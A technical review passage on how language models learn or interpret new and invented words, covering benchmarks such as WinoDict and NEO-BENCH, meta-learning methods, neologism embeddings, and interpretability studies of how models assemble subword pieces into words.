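score = log P(rest, given start + candidate 1) − log P(rest, given start + candidate 2)

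A positive score means the model prefers candidate 1. The definition came after the sentence, as part of "rest". The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 50. The model saw five worked examples first, but the people saw none.

| | Winograd, invented word | Winograd, original word | WinoGrande, invented word | WinoGrande, original word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 59.1 | 87.2 | 52.4 | 67.4 |
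| PaLM 62B | 70.3 | 92.2 | 59.7 | 78.2 |
| PaLM 540B | 78.6 | 95.6 | 68.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 72.9 | 91.1 | 61.3 | 72.5 |
| People | 91.7 | 96.5 | 83.3 | 94.0 |

PaLM 540B, a Google model and the largest in the test, lost 17 points on each set when it had to rely on a definition. People lost about 5 and 11 points, though their scores for invented words come from only ten volunteers, who answered 15 questions each. Their scores for the original words come from an earlier study.

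Further tests on PaLM 540B help explain why its scores fell. Without any definition it scored about 52%, so it could not work out the answer from the sentences alone. Adding a definition to the original word lowered its score by less than two points, so the extra text was not the main problem. When a synonym replaced the definition, its scores rose to 88.4% and 78.2%, which shows that the model was much better at swapping one word for another than at using a description. It also did better with the definition after the sentence than before it, although readers would normally want it first. Giving a familiar word a new definition was harder than using an invented word, with scores of 75.6% and 60.4%, apparently because the old meaning interfered.

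The definitions all belonged to existing English words, so a model could have worked out that "plest" means "fear" and then solved the original puzzle. Eisenschlos and colleagues therefore wrote 20 more items about meanings for which English has no single word, such as "to wear something for the first time" (Spanish "estrenar"). PaLM 540B got 76% of these right. This suggests it did not need an English equivalent, although 20 items are too few for a precise comparison.

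Nobody appears to have published WinoDict scores for current models, so the 17-point gap describes models from 2022. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists a score of 87.5% for GPT-4 on WinoGrande, which uses ordinary words. Newer models could therefore still fail some WinoDict items because the puzzle is hard rather than because the word is new. A new test would need to include the original sentences to separate these two causes.

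### Inferring a meaning from examples

Nonce2Vec and à la carte calculate an embedding for each new word from the sentences around it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, instead trained a model to infer meanings as it reads. Their method, Minnow, gives the model practice on thousands of words:

1. Choose an uncommon word, such as "ski", and collect five sentences that contain it.
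2. Replace the word with a placeholder token. Every word gets the same placeholder, so its embedding cannot store the meaning of any one of them.
3. Join the sentences and train the model to predict each next token. After reading that people do this on tall mountains with lots of snow, a model that has inferred something about skiing will find "down the snowy mountain" easier to predict.
4. Repeat with the next word.

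In one study, researchers trained small models from scratch on two collections of text, each roughly as large as the language a child hears in a year, and tested them on words kept out of training. A model was given four sentences for each of four new words and had to match another sentence to the right word. Guessing would score 25%. The small models scored 72% on one collection and 77% on the other, while Llama 3 8B, which was trained on far more text, scored 71% and 78%.

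Minnow also raised Llama's scores, to 79% and 87%. This training changed only the embeddings of the placeholder and of the token that separates the sentences, so Llama must already have had much of the ability to infer a word's meaning, and the training made that ability easier to use.

A model can often match sentences by topic alone, since a sentence about snow probably belongs with other sentences about snow. A second test prevented this by using sentences on unrelated topics. It gave the model one word in "A ___ needs two people" and another in "She ___ at the group", then tested whether the model could choose the one that fitted an unrelated sentence requiring a noun or a verb. Minnow raised Llama's accuracy from 64% to 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

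The retrained models' definitions were often close but imprecise. In one example, a collector inspects an antique watch and, to the seller's disappointment, calls it a ___. The model defined the missing word as "a thing that is not genuine or authentic". The word was "swiz", which means a deception or trick. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the retrained models' definitions 37% to 39% of the time and the original models' 29% to 33% of the time, and called the rest ties. "Swiz" is a real word that may have been in Llama's training data, so the model might have recognised the missing word instead of learning a new one. The small models could not have done this, because their training text did not contain the test words.

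### Text with its content words replaced

On its own, "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" could mean almost anything. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, gave language models whole passages with made-up words like these and asked for a translation into ordinary English. With the rest of the passage as context, a model translated this sentence as "He dragged a spare chair". The original, from an unpublished text, had "a second chair".

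In the passages, random strings that look like English replaced most nouns, verbs and other content words. Grammatical words such as "the" and "with" and endings such as "-ed" remained, and a replaced word usually received the same string each time it occurred. One passage came from a sports article that appeared on the day of the test, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could not have trained on it. The model correctly translated "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" as 88 receptions for 884 yards. It recognised American football from the numbers and the phrasing, but it named the teams as the Giants and the Eagles instead of the Steelers and the Dolphins.

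Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, had models translate Jabberwockified versions of 150 passages of fiction, screenplays and speech back into ordinary English. They scored each translation by how similar its embedding was to the original's, with 1 meaning identical. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.59. Its translations averaged 0.43 against other passages of the same genre, so it had recovered more than the genre. In nine pairs of texts on matching topics, unpublished student essays scored 0.61 and texts from the training data 0.69, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-5.1 completely recovered only one passage, from *Great Expectations*, which was in its training data, but its translation of one unpublished essay also came close to the original, at 0.92. Models without training in written reasoning did the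 task badly or not at all.

These results are better evidence that models can recover the old words than that they learn the new ones. When Lupyan and Yang replaced every content word with the same string, "BLANK", the average score was still 0.59. That text contains no new words to learn, so most of the information must come from the grammatical words, punctuation and word order. Removing capital letters and numbers, by contrast, lowered the score to 0.48. GPT-5.1 was also much better at recovering common words than rare ones, as expected if it fills gaps with likely English. When the context held too few clues, models substituted something else that fitted. For example, a question about whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw became a question about the flavour enhancer MSG.

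GPT-5.1 may also learn nonsense words from the passage they appear in. It translated a nonsense word better if the word occurred several times, even after the researchers controlled for how common the original word was. People can learn from such text too. Lupyan and Yang cite an experiment in which adults read a 600-word children's story with nonsense words. Afterwards, 38% chose "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", which had replaced "cricket", compared with none of those who had not read the story.

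A text adventure called *The Gostak* comes closer to a test of learning, because the player has to use the new words. Nearly all its nouns and verbs are invented, and it answers an invalid command with "That's not a dape I recognise." After playing for ten minutes, a model correctly defined "dape" as a valid command and "gostak" as the character the player controls. It had also found commands that the game accepted, such as "vorl". Many of its other definitions were too vague to be useful, such as "performing an action on an object or entity" for "gomb". Dictionaries that players have posted online may have been in the training data, but Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas report that models without web access could not translate the words until they had played. The session shows that a model can learn words this way, but they describe only one, so it is unclear how reliably models do so.

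### New words in new sentence patterns

Someone who reads "the dog blicked the ball" can tell that "the ball was blicked by the dog" is also grammatical. Three studies have tested whether small models can extend a new word to other sentences in this way.

Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023), in *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, added two nouns to the vocabularies of BERT and two related models. A "thax" was something that people spray or load, and a "gorx" was where they put it. The researchers trained only the embeddings of the two nouns, using 12 sentences such as "I sprayed the thax onto the door". They then tested the models on 78 sentence patterns, including "It was the thax that the gorx was sprayed with". The models gave the right noun the higher probability 81% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers attribute this to the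 way embeddings group words by meaning. If the new embedding resembles those of things people spray, the model can treat "thax" much as it treats "paint".

The models had more difficulty with an invented verb that had its own restrictions on which nouns could be its subject and object. They learned these restrictions from 288 sentences and applied them correctly in questions that kept the nouns in the same order, but did poorly on passives, which reverse the order. The models had learned which nouns come before and after the verb, but did not consistently connect this with who does what to whom. With "spray", they could draw on the many passive sentences in their original training data.

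Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, varied how closely the training sentences resembled the test. In one task, a model had to prefer "wug has devoted herself" to "wug has devoted himself". It could have learned that "wug" is female from three kinds of evidence:

- The correct test sentence itself, "wug has devoted herself".
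- A sentence with the same structure but other words, such as "wug is painting herself".
- A sentence with a different structure, such as "wug judges her work".

The researchers inserted such sentences up to 100 times into 16 million words of Wikipedia text and trained a small model on it. They did this for seven grammatical patterns, replacing "wug" with a special token so the spelling gave no hints. The model learned from exact copies of the test sentence, which it could do by memorizing them. For some patterns it learned nothing from sentences with the same structure but different words, and sentences with a different structure rarely helped. It may have had particular trouble when several words separated the new word from the clue.

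*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, April 2026) reported a similar failure with categories. Toddlers who learn several names, each for objects of one shape, come to expect the next new name to go with a shape too. Cacioli trained very small models on made-up sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", in which "mundi" is a shape, "zeppo" a colour and "frell" a texture. Blickets all had the same shape but varied in colour and texture. When choosing between two shapes, the models were right 100% of the time for nouns from the training data and 50% to 52% of the time for new ones.

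The second figure is less damaging than it looks, because nothing in the training data reveals the shape of a noun that never occurs there. Even a child who had fully grasped the rule would have to guess. In a more informative follow-up test, Cacioli gave the models one sentence about a new noun, "zull", and then asked for the shape of a zull. The average rank of the correct shape improved from 5.65 to 4.28. But the rank of that same shape improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The models had become more likely to repeat a shape they had just read, but had not linked it to the zull. One cause was that the new nouns' embeddings were untrained, which made the nouns nearly indistinguishable inside the network. Large models usually read a new word as a series of familiar subwords, so they would not have this particular problem.

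### Storing a new word in the weights

A model can keep a new word if someone adds a token for it and trains that token's embedding. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, did this with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and left all its other weights unchanged. Their new words stood for ways of answering, such as answering in a single sentence. The training data consisted of 700 questions, each followed by "Give me a ___ answer" with the new word in the gap. A stronger model supplied three suitable replies to each question. The examples included no explanation of the word's meaning. Training adjusted the embedding to make the suitable replies more probable, both outright and relative to Gemma's usual replies.

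Hewitt and colleagues scored each word by how far it moved Gemma from its usual behaviour to that of the training replies:

share of gap closed = (result − usual behaviour) / (training replies − usual behaviour)

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training replies averaged 1.2. With the new word for single-sentence answers, Gemma's answers shortened to an average of about two sentences, closing 98% of that gap.

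They then asked Gemma what each word meant. They checked each explanation by putting it into the prompt in place of the word and measuring whether it had the same effect. The table gives the percentage of the gap closed by the new word, by Gemma's longer description of it, and by the best one-word synonym Gemma offered.

| What the word stood for | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
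| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Single-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusals | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |

Most of the descriptions worked nearly as well as the words, so Gemma could put into English much of what training had stored in the embedding. For the word that stood for wrong answers, it described replies that lack "complete, coherent, or meaningful answers" and are "like a digital shrug". Gemma could also use a word without describing it well. The word for frequent use of "like" worked fully, but its description closed only a third of the gap.

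One synonym Gemma gave for the single-sentence word, "lack", looked wrong but worked. When the researchers requested "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. One such request, for a tiramisu recipe, produced "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, an article about the same research, notes that asking Gemma directly for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same terse tone. It also says that nobody yet knows under what conditions a model can describe what it has learned in this way.

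Hewitt and colleagues also tried putting ten examples of a concept in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned from these quite well, but Gemma, a small model, did far worse than it had with a trained embedding. Gemma can read the trained word but cannot write it, because its output is still limited to the old vocabulary. The trained words also act as instructions about style, so the experiment does not show that training an embedding could teach a model what a new object is.

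### Real coinages

Zheng and colleagues' test, NEO-BENCH, contains 2,505 English words and phrases that mostly emerged between 2020 and 2023. The researchers gathered them from Reddit, news articles and existing lists, and checked Google search trends to confirm that many were spreading. In one experiment, they took 100 sentences that each contained a new word and made a second version of each, replacing the new word with a common one that fitted. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three commercial translation systems correctly translated 34% to 47% of the original sentences into Chinese, compared with 67% to 73% of the versions with common words. A typical mistake was to translate "doomscrolling", the habit of reading bad news online for too long, as something like "doom rolling".

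Other tasks used 750 of the words. Given a passage with a gap and six options, older models such as T5 and GPT-J chose the new word 32% of the time on average, and newer models scored about 27 percentage points higher. When asked to define a word without context, the older models were right 12% of the time, and the newer ones scored about 48 points higher. A model cannot work out from the words alone that an "angel shot" is a coded request for a bartender's help, and one model described it as a cocktail of whiskey and cream. The newer models had probably read many of the words in training, so their lead on definitions shows more about what they had stored than about how well they learn.

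Models that handled a word correctly in one task sometimes failed with it in another. In the translation experiment, GPT-4 passed all the other checks for 64 of the 100 words, but it translated only 34 of the 64 sentences containing those words well. How hard a word was to predict was also a poor guide to how well models understood it. Words not built from existing ones were the hardest to predict, but models defined and translated them better than blends and other words made from familiar parts. Many blends are rare, so models may have had little chance to learn them, and recognising the parts did not make up for that.

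Learning is also hard to separate from memory in the 2026 test of Chinese coinages. Zhao and colleagues took the words from public websites, including Moegirlpedia, a wiki about fan culture, so a model may have trained on the pages that explain them.

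## How a model assembles pieces into a word, from 2024

Llama 2, an open model from Meta, receives "northeastern" as n + ort + he + astern. None of these pieces indicates the word's meaning, yet the model usually handles such words without trouble. It combines the subwords into one representation of the word, a process researchers call detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to a 2022 study that found units in a model responding to "Libertarian" as a whole, although the tokenizer had split it. Since 2024, several groups have studied where and how this happens, mostly with words the models had already learned.

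### Layers, attention and feed-forward blocks

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token in the text. The hidden state starts as the token's embedding, and each layer updates it in two steps. Attention adds information from other positions, and a feed-forward block then processes each position separately and adds its result. Because both steps add to the hidden state instead of replacing it, later layers can use what earlier ones contributed. Llama 2 7B, the model used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers.

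To decide how much position i takes from position j, attention computes a score from their hidden states and converts the scores into shares that sum to 1:

score_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

share_ij = e^(score_ij) / Σ_m e^(score_im)

update_i = Σ_j share_ij × v_j

The layer computes the vectors q, k and v from the hidden states, using matrices learned in training. The length of q is d. Suppose the model reads "poor" as po + or, and at "or" the scores are 2 for "po" and 1 for "or" itself. The shares are then 0.73 and 0.27. Each layer has several sets of these matrices, called attention heads, which work in parallel.

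In these models, the hidden state at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones. The state at "po" cannot reflect the "or" that follows, so the model cannot combine all the pieces of the word until it reaches the last one.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments that deleted or swapped whole layers to see which ones the model needed. It proposes that models work in four stages, starting with detokenization. The other three build features from the context, predict the next token and refine that prediction.

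### Recovering a word from its last piece

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, first tested whether hidden states distinguish words from non-words. They took 10,000 English words that Llama 2 splits into two to four tokens, and made non-words by shuffling the tokens among them. Tokens from the end of a word, such as "ing", stayed at the end. They recorded the hidden state of each item's last token and classified it as word or non-word using the four most similar items in a training set. Accuracy was close to chance (50%) in the first layers and peaked at 89% in layer 13. It reached only 61% when they used the next-to-last token, so the result depends on the word being complete.

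The classifier tended to mistake rare words, such as "Unitarianism", for non-words, and word-like strings, such as "nonwith", for words. It distinguished real words from a database of invented English-like words even more easily than from the shuffled non-words. This suggests that the hidden states reflect whether a word was in the model's training data, not just whether its pieces fit together, although the invented words may also have been easier to identify because they split into unusual pieces.

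A second experiment tested whether the last piece comes to represent the particular word. Kaplan and colleagues took words that are normally single tokens and split them artificially, for example "cats" into ca + ts. At each layer, they found the vocabulary token whose embedding best matched the hidden state of the last piece. This token was the original word for over 80% of the words in layer 15 of Llama 2, and for 93.2% in at least one layer. They also introduced typos, such as "develoment", which splits into de + vel + oment. The closest match was the correctly spelled word for about 40% of the typos at the best layer, and for 66% in at least one layer.

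This method works only if the word has an embedding to compare with. For words that the tokenizer always splits, the researchers used a technique called Patchscopes:

1. They ran the word through the model, preceded by the text that came before it in its source.
2. They copied the hidden state of its last token from one layer.
3. They gave the model the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", with the copied hidden state in place of the embedding of X.
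4. They checked whether the model wrote out the whole word.

With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, the model did so for 64% of the words, although it had never received such vectors as input in training. It succeeded with at least one layer for 77.4% of the words.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the model has an inner lexicon, a store of words much larger than its vocabulary, and that the missing 22.6% may not be in it. Some of these hidden states might instead represent the word's meaning but not enough of its spelling to write it out. The successes don't prove that the model represents a word as a unit, because a hidden state that merely listed the pieces in order would also let the model write them out again.

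### Token erasure

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) present evidence against the idea that a model represents a word as a simple list of pieces. They trained simple classifiers to identify nearby tokens from a hidden state in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Given the hidden state at "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, one classifier had to identify the current token, "Wars", and another the previous token, "Star". At the last token of a name or multi-token word, accuracy fell sharply in the early layers, even for the current token, but other tokens did not show this drop. They call the effect erasure and interpret it as a trace of the pieces merging into a unit.

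Some of the spelling information must remain, because Kaplan and colleagues got Llama 2 to write out most such words from the same position. It has probably changed into a form that the classifiers cannot detect.

Feucht and colleagues used erasure to search for token sequences that a model treats as units. They scored each sequence by how much the classifiers' probabilities for the correct tokens fell between layers 1 and 9. A fall raised the score if the token was inside the sequence and lowered it if the token was outside. In an article about the pianist Thelonious Monk, "dramatic" and "twists", both split by the tokenizer, scored highest. Across 500 Wikipedia articles, the method found about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but the method found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama 3, whose tokenizer splits fewer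 words, only 5% of the sequences were multi-token words or names.

The study covered only names already familiar to the models. Repeating it with invented names of towns or people would help show whether erasure happens only when a model has seen the word before, or whenever the pieces form something that resembles a word.

### From the first piece to the last

Kaplan and colleagues also studied how the parts of a layer contribute. They measured attention in 5,571 two-token words and compared it with attention from ordinary single-token words to the word before. In layers 1 and 2, the second half of a split word attended to the first half much more than a single-token word attended to its neighbour. In most later layers it attended less. (Layer numbers start at zero, so layer 1 is the second layer.)

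Kaplan and colleagues then looked at the feed-forward blocks, using words such as "eating" split into eat + ing. In about 5% of layers, the block's contribution at the last piece closely matched the embedding of the whole word. Deleting these contributions cut the recovery rate from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number at random had little effect. The deletions also made the model worse at naming the capitals of countries whose names had been split in two. Its accuracy fell from 88% to 74% after random deletions and to 41% after targeted ones. They concluded that attention gathers the pieces and that the feed-forward blocks then retrieve the word from the inner lexicon.

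### Pairs of words that share a piece

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the two steps more precisely. They artificially split words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, so that they could compare the result with each word's normal representation. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the hidden state of the split word's last piece and that of the same word as a single token, both taken from layer 30, the second-to-last layer. A value near 1 means that the model has rebuilt its usual representation of the word.

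Canonicity also predicts whether the model's top prediction for the next token will be the same as for the unsplit word. The two predictions matched 78% of the time for the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time for the lowest fifth.

Splitting a word into meaningful parts can give a worse result than splitting it elsewhere. The alien split sh + own has a canonicity of 0.96, while show + n, which isolates a real ending, has only 0.29. After show + n, the model's top prediction was "ights", as if the final "n" were the start of "nights". Llama 2 normally reads "shown" as one token, so its training included few examples of either split.

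To find out which parts of the network matter, Busigin and Pinter built two sets of word pairs. Each pair has one successful split and one failed split, and the two words share a piece:

- Same first piece: fo + lder gives a good representation of "folder" (canonicity 0.94), but fo + od gives a bad one of "food" (0.51). There are 6,254 such pairs.
- Same last piece: po + or gives a good representation of "poor" (0.91), but err + or gives a bad one of "error" (0.48). There are 6,409 such pairs.

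They then used activation patching, which replaces one part of the model's computation on one input with the same part from another input. For example, they ran err + or through the model, but at "or" they replaced the attention output of one layer with the output from po + or. If the final representation moved towards "poor", the replaced part must have carried information about "po". They measured the effect as

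share of gap closed = (patched − unpatched) / (successful − unpatched)

All three terms are similarities to the single-token representation of the successful word, here "poor". On average, the similarity was 0.43 for the unpatched run and 0.95 for the successful one, so closing half the gap would raise the unpatched run's similarity to 0.69. The table shows the largest effects.

| Output replaced at the last piece | Same last piece | Same first piece |
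|---|---|---|
| Attention | 53% (layer 1) | 1% (layer 1) |
| Feed-forward block | 28% (layer 2) | 53% (layer 1) |

When only the first pieces differ, information about the difference has to reach the last piece through attention. A single layer, the second of 32, accounts for over half the gap. When the first pieces are the same, the attention outputs are nearly identical, and the outcome depends on how the feed-forward block combines them with the last piece. Some of the second 53% may reflect information about "lder", which the replaced output also carries.

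Two controls support the interpretation. Replacing the same outputs with those from an unrelated word closed only 8% of the gap for attention and 12% for the feed-forward block. In ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", replacing the attention output closed 6%, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure. Using the attention output from the successful split also raised how often the model's top prediction matched that for the successful word, from 3.5% to 28%. The successful splits themselves matched 60% of the time.

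The attention signal is small, and three attention heads account for most of it. Their output points only slightly towards the embedding of the whole word (an average cosine of 0.05). Attention therefore passes information about the first piece to the last position, rather than the whole word, and the feed-forward block builds the word from that information.

### Longer words and other models

Models take more layers to assemble words split into more pieces, but the number of layers doesn't grow in proportion. Busigin and Pinter compared pairs such as ant + ic + ipa + tion and part + ic + ipa + tion, which differ only in the first piece. They replaced the whole hidden state at the last piece and recorded the first layer at which this replacement closed 80% of the gap. In Llama 2, this was layer 2 for words in two pieces, layer 5 for words in three and layer 6 for words in six.

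The middle pieces pass information along. Corrupting their hidden states lowered canonicity at the last piece by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. Each middle piece mattered in only two or three layers, which began about one layer later for each successive piece.

Busigin and Pinter found both steps, attention and then the feed-forward block, in all twelve models they tested. The table lists seven of these models and the layer at which the replacement first closed 80% of the gap in each.

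| Model | Layers | Position encoding | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 28 | RoPE | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | RoPE | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | RoPE | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| BLOOM 7B | 30 | ALiBi | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 24 | Learned | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| OPT 6.7B | 32 | Learned | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | Learned | 7 | 14 | 17 |

RoPE and ALiBi build the distance between two tokens into the attention score. The models marked "learned" instead add a vector for each absolute position, such as the 17th, to the token's embedding, so they have to compute which token comes just before. Busigin and Pinter suggest that this explains the extra layers. GPT-J and GPT-Neo fit this explanation well, because they share a tokenizer and a training corpus but encode position differently. But they also differ in size, and nobody has yet tested the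 explanation by changing the position encoding alone.

Kamoda and colleagues had found signs of the first step in GPT-2 without running any text through it. They used the first layer's weights to calculate how strongly attention links each pair of tokens, ignoring position. Two attention heads gave "sap" their highest score for the piece "iens", as in "sapiens", and one of them also linked "tarian" strongly to "Liber". Other parts of the weights gave higher scores to nearby positions. These links are only a beginning in GPT-2, because only about 2% of the gap had closed by layer 1 in its two largest versions. But the weights assign a score to every pair of tokens, including pairs that have never formed a word, so attention could in principle link the pieces of a new word too.

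Hidden states in early layers can also help predict whether the process will succeed. Busigin and Pinter took the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, and calculated the difference between their average hidden states in layer 2 of Llama 2. When they scored other splits by how far they lay in that direction, a successful split scored higher than a failed one 94% of the time, although leaving out the middle 60% of splits made the task easier. A program might be able to use these scores to flag misread words before the model answers.

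### Lookup or calculation

Kaplan and colleagues describe the second step as retrieval, while Busigin and Pinter describe it as a continuous transformation. To test this, Busigin and Pinter multiplied the output of the layer 1 feed-forward block by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at the normal factor of 1, then declined. They argue that this smooth curve rules out discrete retrieval, which would have produced a sudden jump.

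The test only weakly distinguishes retrieval from transformation, because it scales the block's output, and a retrieved vector would also have a gradual effect if it were added gradually. Scaling the block's input would be a more direct test, because a lookup might then switch abruptly from one word to another. The two accounts are also more similar than their names suggest. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft", meaning that the model combines several vectors to represent a word and may retrieve the same word in more than one layer.

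The difference matters for unseen words because no lexicon acquired in training can have entries for them. A strict lookup would find nothing or return a similar known word, much as ChatGPT gave "blushed" as the past tense of the invented verb "blus". A continuous transformation gives some result for any combination of pieces, so the model would have a representation of "tegornable", though not necessarily a useful one. A soft lexicon could also produce a representation by blending the entries for similar words, as an analogy model does with stored examples. From the outside, such blending would be hard to distinguish from a general transformation.

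Busigin and Pinter's experiments do not test unseen words directly. Every word they used also exists as a single token, because canonicity is measured against that token, and most such words are common. Busigin and Pinter say detokenization probably matters most for rare words, technical terms and proper names, but they leave open whether the same mechanism handles them.

*What's in a Name?* (2026) examines how models interpret drug names, whose endings often indicate a type of drug, as "-statin" does for drugs that lower cholesterol. The study applied activation patching to invented names, comparing those with a real ending to those invented throughout. In roughly layers 2 to 10, information about the ending had its strongest effect at the last token of the name. In later layers, the effect moved to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. For drugs whose names the models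 interpreted by their endings, real names and invented names with real endings gave similar results. A model can thus use a familiar ending on a stem it has never seen, at about the depth where known words are detokenized. Names with real endings are still partly familiar, so the result may not extend to words like "wug".

### Adding up the pieces in different models

Models from different families may combine pieces in different ways. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) compared six models from five families in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*. They used 3,432 English words, such as "limit" (li + mit), that every model had as a single token and could also build from two smaller tokens. The two pieces could differ between models. They ran the pieces through each model separately and combined their hidden states by addition, multiplication or absolute difference.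 They used 2,745 of the words to find the rotation that best aligned the combined vectors with the whole-word vectors. They then tested how often the combined vectors for the other 687 words were closest to the right word.

Addition worked best in every model, but not equally well. In Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, the sums matched the whole words well in nearly all layers. In Qwen2.5 and Falcon, the match was good at first but weakened in the later layers. In Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the match was moderate for the embeddings and almost disappeared after that.

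The Llama models did much better when they read the two pieces together before the researchers added the hidden states. This fits the finding that Llama 2 combines pieces largely through attention between them. Peng and colleagues suggest that the improvement could also be a sign of memorization. The versions of the models without instruction training showed the same three patterns, so the differences arise in pretraining. The developers have not published enough about their training data to explain these differences.

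Words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared", matched the sums of their pieces' vectors better than words without them, such as "progress", even though the pieces often did not line up with the meaningful parts. A simple classifier given only the sums could also distinguish the two kinds of word, with an F1 score above 80 in all six models, compared with 56 for guessing. The sums therefore contain some information about a word's structure, even in models where they do not match the vector of the whole word.

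### Words in single letters

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that can handle text split into single characters works with the characters directly or first rebuilds the words. At every layer, they compared each hidden state with the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary and kept the five best matches. Their recovery score is the share of the question's normal tokens that appear among these matches. The table gives the highest score in any layer and the accuracy on an easy set of science questions.

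| Model | Accuracy, normal tokens | Accuracy, single characters | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | 69.9% |

All three models recovered many of the words, but their scores were a poor guide to how much accuracy they lost. Qwen2.5 lost the least accuracy despite having the lowest score, and Llama 3.2 lost the most. This may be partly because Llama 3.2 recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the rest much later. Larger models in the same family recovered more words early on and lost less accuracy.

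Yang and colleagues tested whether the models use the recovered words by removing the component of the letters' hidden states that pointed towards the word the letters spelled. Accuracy dropped substantially when they did this from the early layers onwards, but hardly changed when they started in the later layers. Preventing the letters of a word from attending to one another in the first five layers reduced word recovery in all three models. Early attention within a word thus seems to matter for single letters, as it does for larger pieces.

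Longer tokens were harder to recover, especially for Qwen2.5, which recovered 86% of two-letter tokens but 39% of those with five or more letters. As in Busigin and Pinter's experiments, every target was a token the model already had. The study therefore explains how a model can recognise a familiar word in an unfamiliar form, but not how it handles an invented word, which has no familiar form to recover.

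### Giving assembled words their own tokens

If the last piece of a word ends up with a hidden state that stands for the whole word, developers can turn that hidden state into an embedding for a new token. The model then reads the word in one step, which saves computation. Kaplan and colleagues did this with Llama 2 as follows:

1. They used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer from which the model could write out the word, and skipped words for which no layer worked.
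2. They used the existing vocabulary to learn a rotation that turns hidden states from that layer into input embeddings, and another that turns them into output embeddings.
3. They applied both rotations to the new word's hidden state.
4. They refined the results with a short training run that left the model's original weights unchanged and took up to half an hour on one graphics processor.

They compared this method with the usual shortcut of averaging the pieces' embeddings. The table shows how often the model's top prediction for the next token was correct.

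| Text | Original vocabulary | New tokens, averaged pieces | New tokens, hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 52.2% | 47.3% | 51.9% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 51.7% | 47.9% | 51.1% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 53.5% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

The new tokens shortened the text by 10.5% to 14.5% with almost no loss of accuracy. Averaging gave poor results, especially in Arabic, which suggests that much of the model's information about these words comes from its layers rather than from the embeddings of the pieces.

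Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025), in *Token Distillation*, reached the same conclusion about words like "palatable", which some models read as pal + at + able. Their method does not search for the layer where the word comes together. It runs sentences containing the word through the model twice, once with the original pieces and once with a single new token, and adjusts the new embedding e to reduce

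loss = average of ‖h_new(e) − h_old‖²

where h_new and h_old are the hidden states of the words that follow, in the two versions. Dobler and colleagues used at most 25 short passages per word in their main experiments and could add 2,500 tokens in under ten minutes. On biomedical questions, eight models averaged 66.5% with the original pieces, 60.8% with averaged embeddings for the new tokens and 64.6% with distilled ones. The method produces only input embeddings, so the model can read the new tokens but needs separate output embeddings to write them.

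Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, tried Kaplan and colleagues' approach in fourteen languages, mainly with Qwen3 30B. They found that models often assemble a word in stages. In one example, the tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into L + ay + la. "Lay" can be read from the second piece in the first layer, and "Layla" from the third piece in the fifth layer. If a model builds words from smaller units, its inner lexicon contains more than whole words, and it could reuse those units in words it has never seen, though Mehta and colleagues did not test whether it does.

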